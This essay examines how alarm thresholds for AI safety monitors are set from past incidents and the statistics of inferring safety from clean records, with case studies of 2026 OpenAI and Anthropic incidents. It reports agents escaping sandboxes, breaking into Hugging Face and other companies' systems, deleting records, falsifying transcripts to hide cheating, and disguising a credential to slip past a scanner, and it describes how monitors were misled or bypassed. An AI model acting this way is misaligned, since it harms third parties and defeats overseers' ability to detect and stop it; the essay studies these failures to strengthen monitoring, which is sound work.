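# Setting alarm thresholds for AI monitors from past incidents when the worst failures have not happened yet

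## How past incidents set the point at which a monitor alarms

In AI safety, a monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that scores another system's activity for signs of harm. Companies use monitors on chatbots, to catch people who want help with an attack, and on agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The threshold is the score at which an alarm sounds or the agent stops. Developers set it largely by checking which score would have caught the failures they already know about. But the technology is young and its worst failures, if they happen at all, are still to come, so a threshold that fits every past incident can still be wrong for the most serious ones.

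### From activity to alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the agent's activity it takes as input, when it produces a score, and how it computes that score. The paper's monitors give a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raise a flag the first time the score reaches the threshold. The timing of the flag also matters. In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to an attacker. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data has gone.

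In the simplest arrangement, a person then reads the session and decides what to do. Human review is slow and expensive, so developers screen traffic with cheaper automated filters first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on filters for requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations and adds almost no computation, scores every request. The system passes requests with low scores, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends the uncertain ones in between, about 8 percent in one configuration, to a full language model to classify. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, which runs from probes through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an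 automated investigation to human responders.

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically once a measurement crosses the threshold. Some arrangements still involve a person but limit that person's discretion. Under the rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which followed a break-in by the company's own models that July, responders to the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they pause the activity. OpenAI says its goal is to shut activity down with no person involved.

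### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with some fixed threshold sorts them like this:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Some researchers instead report the miss rate, the share of harmful events that the monitor does not flag, which would be 20 percent in this table. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests 22 language models as monitors, gives a miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or about 29 percent, so a reviewer would find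 nothing wrong in roughly seven out of ten alarms. The base rate is the share of monitored events that are harmful, here 1 percent.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The developer cannot control the base rate, and a low base rate reduces precision even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Partly for that reason, Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by their recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which they cap at 10 percent. Misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it, so any measure that depends on how common misuse is would mislead.

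### How developers choose the threshold

Developers tune a monitor's alarm threshold on a file of past incidents and a sample of ordinary traffic. An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as one class of incident, but the OECD's definition and the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A developer who files only actual harm cannot tune the monitor on an agent's failed attempt to delete a database. The sample of ordinary traffic should include harmless requests that look like attacks, such as the questions in Google DeepMind's collection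 about how a well-known data breach happened.

The developer runs the monitor over both the past incidents and the honest work and compares the scores. Some incidents look tame and some honest work looks alarming, so the scores overlap and no threshold separates the two cleanly. The developer usually has to choose a threshold based on how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. If they can look into about 200 for every 10,000 sessions, the false-alarm rate has to stay near 2 percent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests for review exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff.

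A monitor's false alarm rate depends on what the developer counts as one event. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a monitor that checks a harmless task ten times, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A monitor can therefore have an acceptable false alarm rate per message and still raise too many false alarms per task to be usable.

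With the budget fixed, the choice of threshold becomes a small optimisation problem, which Gao writes as

$$\max_t R_1(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_0(t) \le \alpha,$$

where $t$ is the threshold, $R_1(t)$ is the share of harmful cases that score above it, $R_0(t)$ is the share of harmless cases that do, and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm budget. Both shares fall as $t$ rises. So for a given way of scoring, the answer is simply the lowest threshold that fits the budget, and past incidents play no part in locating it. Their influence comes before and after that step. Developers train the scoring function on known failures, pick the monitor that catches most of them, and look at the resulting recall to judge whether the budget is big enough.

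In Google DeepMind's version, known attacks directly affect the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set no hard limit on errors. They gave errors on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on attack-like harmless requests a weight of 2, then chose the threshold with the smallest weighted error on a validation set. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and the filter should almost never block an ordinary user.

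Finally, a developer can run a replay test, which checks whether the monitor would have caught past incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one. The company had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after it misbehaved, then put it back into a small set of the same situations with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The model may not have misbehaved in the same way the second time, because its behaviour is partly random and the company could only imperfectly recreate the original conditions. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been tuning them since to interrupt users less.

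A threshold can perform worse than intended even on cases much like those used to set it. Gao tested a monitor that, given one harmful attempt and one harmless one, scored the harmful one higher 92 percent of the time. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases in the test. Two other monitors with thresholds set for a 10 percent false alarm rate had rates of 19 and 20 percent. The sample of 38 was small, and below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but a monitor that catches nothing at its working threshold is no use to an operator, however well it ranks cases overall.

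### Failures missing from the record

An unseen failure is one that is absent from the record, and it can be absent for three different reasons.

The worst failure may be too rare to appear in the record. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard from an older industry: American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Flight hours measure exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. An aircraft system that only just met the target would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such an error in a million hours. A system ten times worse would have about a 1 in 100 chance, so a million hours without a catastrophic error would do little to distinguish the two.

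The worst failure may be larger than anything in the record. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If the same mistake ran through the databases of thousands of companies at once, the kind of failure would be familiar, but the loss would far exceed any the developer had recorded. Outcomes like this lie in the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds its rarest and largest outcomes. Averages hide the tail, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would appear reliable.

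A failure may also be of a kind not seen before. When OpenAI's earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, they stopped and went back to the user. The model built for long tasks often kept trying, and in one case it found a way out after about an hour. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved, while many of the controls in use judged actions one at a time. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured any of these behaviors. On its alignment blog, OpenAI treats such "unknown unknowns" as inevitable and expects them to surface only once models are used in the full range of real situations.

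One event can be all of these at once. The distinction still matters because more exposure will eventually bring a rare failure into the record, but it won't record failures that require an ability only the next model has.

### The argument against tuning to the record

The worry about thresholds can now be put as an argument.

1. Developers choose thresholds by performance on recorded incidents.
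2. Records under-represent the failures that matter most.
3. A monitor tuned to the record does worse on failures unlike those in it.

Therefore, such tuning systematically misses catastrophes.

Developers' own accounts largely support the claim that they use past incidents to set thresholds, if "thresholds" includes the monitor itself as well as the number at which it alarms. After the July break-in, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall on the behaviours involved "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that future incidents may not resemble that one.

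Some gaps in the incident record are unavoidable, because the worst event can't be recorded until it happens, but others come from how incidents are reported. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. An organisation that built its record from monitors alone would have missed more than a third of those incidents.

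Experiments show that monitors can do worse on inputs unlike those used to build them. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe on short prompts and also chose its threshold on short prompts. It missed about 10 percent of attacks in short prompts and 88 percent of attacks in very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses on long attacks to about 1 percent. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed just 3 percent, so the drop in performance is avoidable. However, its designers knew it would face long prompts and built it to handle them.

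The direction of the error is also hard to predict. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates several detectors on subject areas left out of their training. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32 percent to 50–72 percent. Another's recall fell to 34.5 percent in banking and 62 percent in email, while a third kept a workable threshold in four of five areas. Changing the model that agents run on can be enough to undo a calibration. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor tuned on agents running one company's model did no better than chance on agents running another's, but worked well again after recalibration on the new agents.

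These comparisons vary the length of the prompt, the subject or the model, but none compares small harms with large ones. The argument is weakest when it extends their results to catastrophes. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a monitor will do worse on failures that differ from the recorded incidents in the features it scores. A very large failure might look, action by action, exactly like a small one, and then the monitor would flag it just as readily. The conclusion follows only if catastrophes differ in those features by enough to score below the threshold.

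The word "systematically" is better justified. A replay test uses the same file of incidents as the tuning did, so it misses whatever the file is missing, and running it more often will not reveal the gap. Pramod and colleagues similarly argue that any benchmark's list of harms is incomplete, so good results on it probably overstate how safe a system is.

The main argument for using past incidents, even though the worst failures have not happened yet, is that smaller failures of the same kind often precede large ones, so past incidents may already include warning signs. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed early signs of the July trouble.

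## What the AI laboratory incidents of 2026 showed about monitors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies published long accounts and ran monitors over the records to see which would have raised an alarm. A monitor can miss harmful activity because nobody ran it on that activity, because its score stayed below the threshold, or because something in its input misled it. Only the second is strictly a threshold error, and it caused few of the misses that year.

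### OpenAI's long-running model

The first case to come to light was a smaller one, involving a model that OpenAI built for very long tasks. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and OpenAI suggests that evaluations meant for shorter tasks may not reveal such behavior.

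In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was slight, but an alarm raised after publication can't undo the publication.

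In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential, and said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. The scanner only checked the text for a pattern, but a monitor that read the reasoning would have seen this admission.

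After pausing the model, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, and it reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models forgot instructions over long sessions, and trained this model to remember them. The new monitor reads the whole session so far, not one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

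OpenAI gives examples of the low-severity misbehaviour that the monitor missed in its replay test. In one, the model started a second agent with looser permissions than the job needed. In another, it searched through other running machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on one machine, but the command timed out. This third case was a near miss, and it counts as low-severity only if one grades what happened rather than what the command would have done.

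### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the company's agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Its 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution.

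The trouble had started two months earlier. The agents worked in sandboxes, many without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent in a training run used the store to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time.

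On 26 June, agents in an evaluation gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool raised an alert about unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found agents using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. This time the responders found the break-in, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

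By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up another message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

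OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered a significant majority of the company's internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but OpenAI acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. According to the technical report, the earlier monitoring effort focused on coding, not research workloads. The only alerts came from ordinary security and system monitoring.

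OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a fresh test would give, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight. Paging the team also doesn't guarantee that it will stop the agents. On 27 June, before OpenAI had its 30-minute rule, responders looked at agents using a message board and probing the network, and let them carry on.

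METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The investigation did not cover the accuracy of OpenAI's own report, so it does not confirm the claim about the monitors.

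METR found that agents tried to falsify their own transcripts to hide their cheating from the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. In either case, lowering the threshold would do little to help a monitor whose only evidence is a transcript that the agent can alter.

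### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three incidents within about a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts for this review, and the search missed a set in which models also had internet access. According to Anthropic's longer assessment that September, it came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent,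 for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring mainly about failures of the same kind. Anthropic built the first stage around internet access, the feature that the known incidents shared, so it screened out any transcript that showed no sign of it. The 98 percent of transcripts screened out could have included a serious failure of another kind.

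All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloading and deleting user records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible, tried eight times to give up, and then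 broke into machines belonging to third parties.

No monitor stopped any of these runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In its July account, Anthropic noted that a test range with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

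In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A separate case suggests that the configuration error was less decisive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

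### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic then tested several monitors on the first three incidents. One was a live monitor that it had built in August to detect and block sandbox escapes. It caught the behaviour reliably, which was expected because Anthropic had designed it with these cases in mind. The other monitors are a more informative test because Anthropic had built them for different purposes.

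| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, shown only the model's actions | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |

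The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so they would have blocked all three incidents. They would have done so almost at once, because the instructions describe an offensive exercise and are enough to trigger them. They also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. A filter that stops every exercise will also stop the harmful ones, so the classifiers' perfect recall here is not evidence that they can distinguish a legitimate exercise from an attack on a real company.

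Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic expects that it would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 case, since that model generally gave up its attack on the real target after a block. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, and auto mode blocked those too. But auto mode let through most of what the internal research model did. According to Anthropic, this happened because the run looked much like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises.

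Anthropic designed the offline monitor to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It reviews transcripts after the fact, using a language model with written instructions and then a second filter. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

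The model's own statements were a poor guide to whether it was acting on real systems and to what it would do. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the history, and they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1 percent of its actions. In another experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Anthropic's researchers had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In September, they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what it said it believed.

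Removing the reasoning from a monitor's input does not always help, though. The offline monitor flagged the internal research model because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the prompts, actions or results. A monitor that ignored the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5 but quite possibly missed the internal research model.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and three incidents are a small sample. METR has an agreement to investigate all four, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. In October, Anthropic also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.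 They worked from that report alone, so their review is not a check on the September replays.

### Why the monitors missed

Gaps in coverage explain the largest monitoring failures. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the July evaluations, and Anthropic had no live monitor on the runs that went wrong. Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed the fourth one because it left out the transcripts that contained it. A different alarm threshold would not have helped in any of these cases, because there was no score to compare with it.

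Relying on past incidents can still mislead a company about where to put its monitors, because the company has little else to go on except its sense of where trouble is likely. Test environments full of fictional targets had looked safe. In 2026, gaps in coverage did more damage than badly set thresholds.

Misleading input explains the offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5, and the disguised credential was an attempt to exploit the same weakness in a simpler tool. Removing the misleading reasoning from the offline monitor's input increased its flags about fiftyfold with no change to the threshold. With that reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the nearly 1,900 actions in the transcript, or about 19. A stricter rule might have caught the run, but it would also stop every honest session of the same length that collects as many flags.

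The best candidates for a true threshold error are auto mode's result on the internal research model and the minor misbehaviour that OpenAI's new monitor let pass. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, the chance that any given three consecutive actions would all be denied would be about 29 percent at the Mythos 5 rate (0.66³), but only about 0.03 percent at the internal research model's rate (0.07³). Denials come in clusters in practice, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a session can contain dozens of denied actions and still be unlikely to reach a person. A rule that counted total denials could alert someone in such a session. The threshold doesn't fully explain auto mode's result, because its instructions also exempted the kind of activity in question.

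OpenAI's tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, and the responders found the right evaluation but decided that it could continue. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in training. It reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Better recall would not have helped in either case, because the warnings had already reached people.

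A miss can also have more than one cause. Nobody was running the offline monitor on the Mythos 5 evaluation, so the immediate cause was a lack of coverage. But if Anthropic had been running it there, the model's reasoning would probably have misled it. A company that fixes only the first cause it finds may not learn about the next until another incident.

### Whether the record contained a warning

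Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. The testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its bounds and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. On this account, past cases included nothing like these incidents, so tuning a monitor to those cases could not have prepared it for them.

Anthropic says the incidents were not a new kind of failure. It had already published milder examples of the two faults it identified, biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a system for users' credentials. OpenAI likewise had years of experience with models that cheat on their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*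 reports that METR had a list of 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents fabricated results, escaped from a test environment or did something their users had not wanted. On this reading, the companies underrated the warnings they had.

The monitor replays give some support to the more hopeful reading. Neither the cyber classifiers nor auto mode was built for these failures, which nobody had foreseen, but one would have stopped all three incidents and the other would have stopped two.

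The warnings were faint, however. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, or one in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour on the ground that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Anthropic had also trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises that teach a model to accept failure and respect limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more useful, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

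Both readings are right if the fault is considered separately from the conditions that brought it out. The fault was already on record, but not the combination of an impossible task and an open route to the internet. After the incidents Anthropic built a simulation of them, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The true rate is uncertain, because the simulation is designed to provoke misbehaviour and the model was right when it concluded that its surroundings were fake. Even so, this was hardly a rare event that the earlier tests missed by bad luck. Those tests had never put the model in that position, so their clean results were almost no evidence of how it would behave there.

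## What a record without a catastrophe shows

A clean record from real use is better evidence than a clean set of tests, since it covers whatever people asked the model to do. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the length of the record.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that every session has the same unknown chance $p$ of a catastrophic failure, that sessions are independent, and that the company would notice any failure. The chance of $n$ clean sessions in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean run can happen by luck even if $p$ is well above zero, so the usual approach is to find the value of $p$ at which such luck would have only a 5 percent chance:

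$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

A million clean sessions are therefore consistent with a catastrophic failure rate as high as 3 per million. That would be 300 failures a month at 100 million sessions a month. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the company would need 300 million clean sessions, or three months of its full traffic.

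### When the monitor can miss a failure

Nobody reads a million sessions, so "clean" usually means that the monitor raised no alarm that proved correct. If the monitor has recall $r$, a session has a chance $rp$ of containing a failure that the monitor also flags. The same steps then give

$$p \approx \frac{3}{rn}.$$

With a recall of 0.4, the bound in the example rises from 3 to 7.5 per million, or from 300 to 750 a month.

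Developers estimate a monitor's recall, $r$, from replay tests, which usually contain few incidents. If the monitor catches all $k$ of them, the lower bound on its recall at 95 percent confidence is the value of $r$ that solves $r^k = 0.05$. Anthropic's cyber classifiers caught all three incidents the company replayed, which on its own is compatible with a recall as low as 37 percent. To show a recall above 95 percent, a monitor would have to catch 59 incidents out of 59, and even that result would apply only to future incidents of the same sort. For an unseen failure, nobody knows $r$, and as $r$ approaches zero the bound stops excluding anything.

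Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. If the search had perfect recall, finding no failure of some new kind would put the rate of that failure below about 6 per billion transcripts. But the first filter dropped failures that left no sign of internet access, so recall for those was close to zero and the bound does not apply to them.

How much detail the log records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Some logs show that the monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A safe outcome after braking also doesn't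 prove that the car needed to brake, because the log can't show what would have happened otherwise. A company whose circuit breaker stops a session faces the same problem when it decides whether to count that session as a failure.

### How much depends on the starting belief

The rule of three gives a bound, but a company may want to know how many failures to expect. For that it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believed about $p$ before it saw the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession uses a prior in which every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ failures in $n$ trials, the chance of a failure on the next trial is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, or about $1/n$ if there were no failures. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives about $1/(2n)$ if there were no failures.

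Other starting beliefs lead much further apart. All the estimates below use the same million clean sessions.

| Belief before the record | Estimated failure rate | Expected failures in 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (Laplace) | 1 per million | 100 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 per million | 50 |
| Laplace, plus 100 million earlier clean sessions | About 0.01 per million | About 1 |
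| Even odds that the failure is impossible, otherwise Laplace | About 1 per trillion | About 0.0001 |

Almost all of the apparently strong evidence of safety in the last row comes from the assumption. If every rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely, a million clean sessions would be extremely unlikely, so the calculation assigns nearly all the probability to "impossible". Estimates from a record that includes failures depend much less on such choices. After 100 failures in a million sessions, Laplace's rule gives 101 per million and the Jeffreys prior about 100.5.

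Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies it to driverless cars and warns that when there are few or no failures, the details of a prior can lead to dangerously unsound reasoning. The method needs only a partial belief that the assessor can justify, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.

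Take an assessor who is 50 percent confident, from engineering evidence, that $p$ is at most 1 per million, and who wants to claim that it is at most 3 per million. The least favourable prior puts the optimistic half of that belief at exactly 1 per million, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other half just above 3 per million, the bad rate at which a clean record is most likely. A million clean sessions have a probability of about $e^{-1} = 0.37$ in the first case and $e^{-3} = 0.05$ in the second. The assessor's confidence in the claim therefore rises to

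$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.88.$$

An assessor who began with 10 percent confidence would reach only 45 percent. If the claim were that $p$ is at most 1 per million, the same figure as in the starting belief, the clean record would not raise confidence in it, because the least favourable prior would put the other half of the probability just above 1 per million, where a clean record is almost as likely as at 1 per million.

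The method can be too pessimistic, because hardly anyone holds a belief concentrated on two points. It is most useful as a check, because a claim that holds under the least favourable prior doesn't depend on the details of anyone's prior, except for the initial 50 percent, which has to come from something other than the record.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Software engineers had this argument in the early 1990s, about aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior belief about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

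$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion more would take a billion clean hours, about 114,000 years. The alternative is to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will run cleanly for a million.

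Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

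One possible solution is to find faults, fix them, and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a debugging experiment. For one program, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each fix usually removes a smaller problem than the one before. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

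Redundancy can also make failure rarer, because two unreliable programs will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. The same applies to a chain of AI monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent only if their misses are independent.

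Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only 16 days. AI companies have a similar advantage because they can run huge numbers of sessions at once. 100 million clean sessions in a month bring the bound down to 3 per 100 million.

Heavier traffic also creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose a company runs $N$ sessions a year and wants to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it should expect no more than 0.01 catastrophes in the coming year. If it has run $n$ sessions without a catastrophe, it needs $3N/n \le 0.01$, so $n$ must be at least $300N$. That is 300 years without a catastrophe at the current volume, whatever the volume is. Testing could shorten this only if the company ran far more test sessions than real ones and the tests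 were realistic enough to count.

### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

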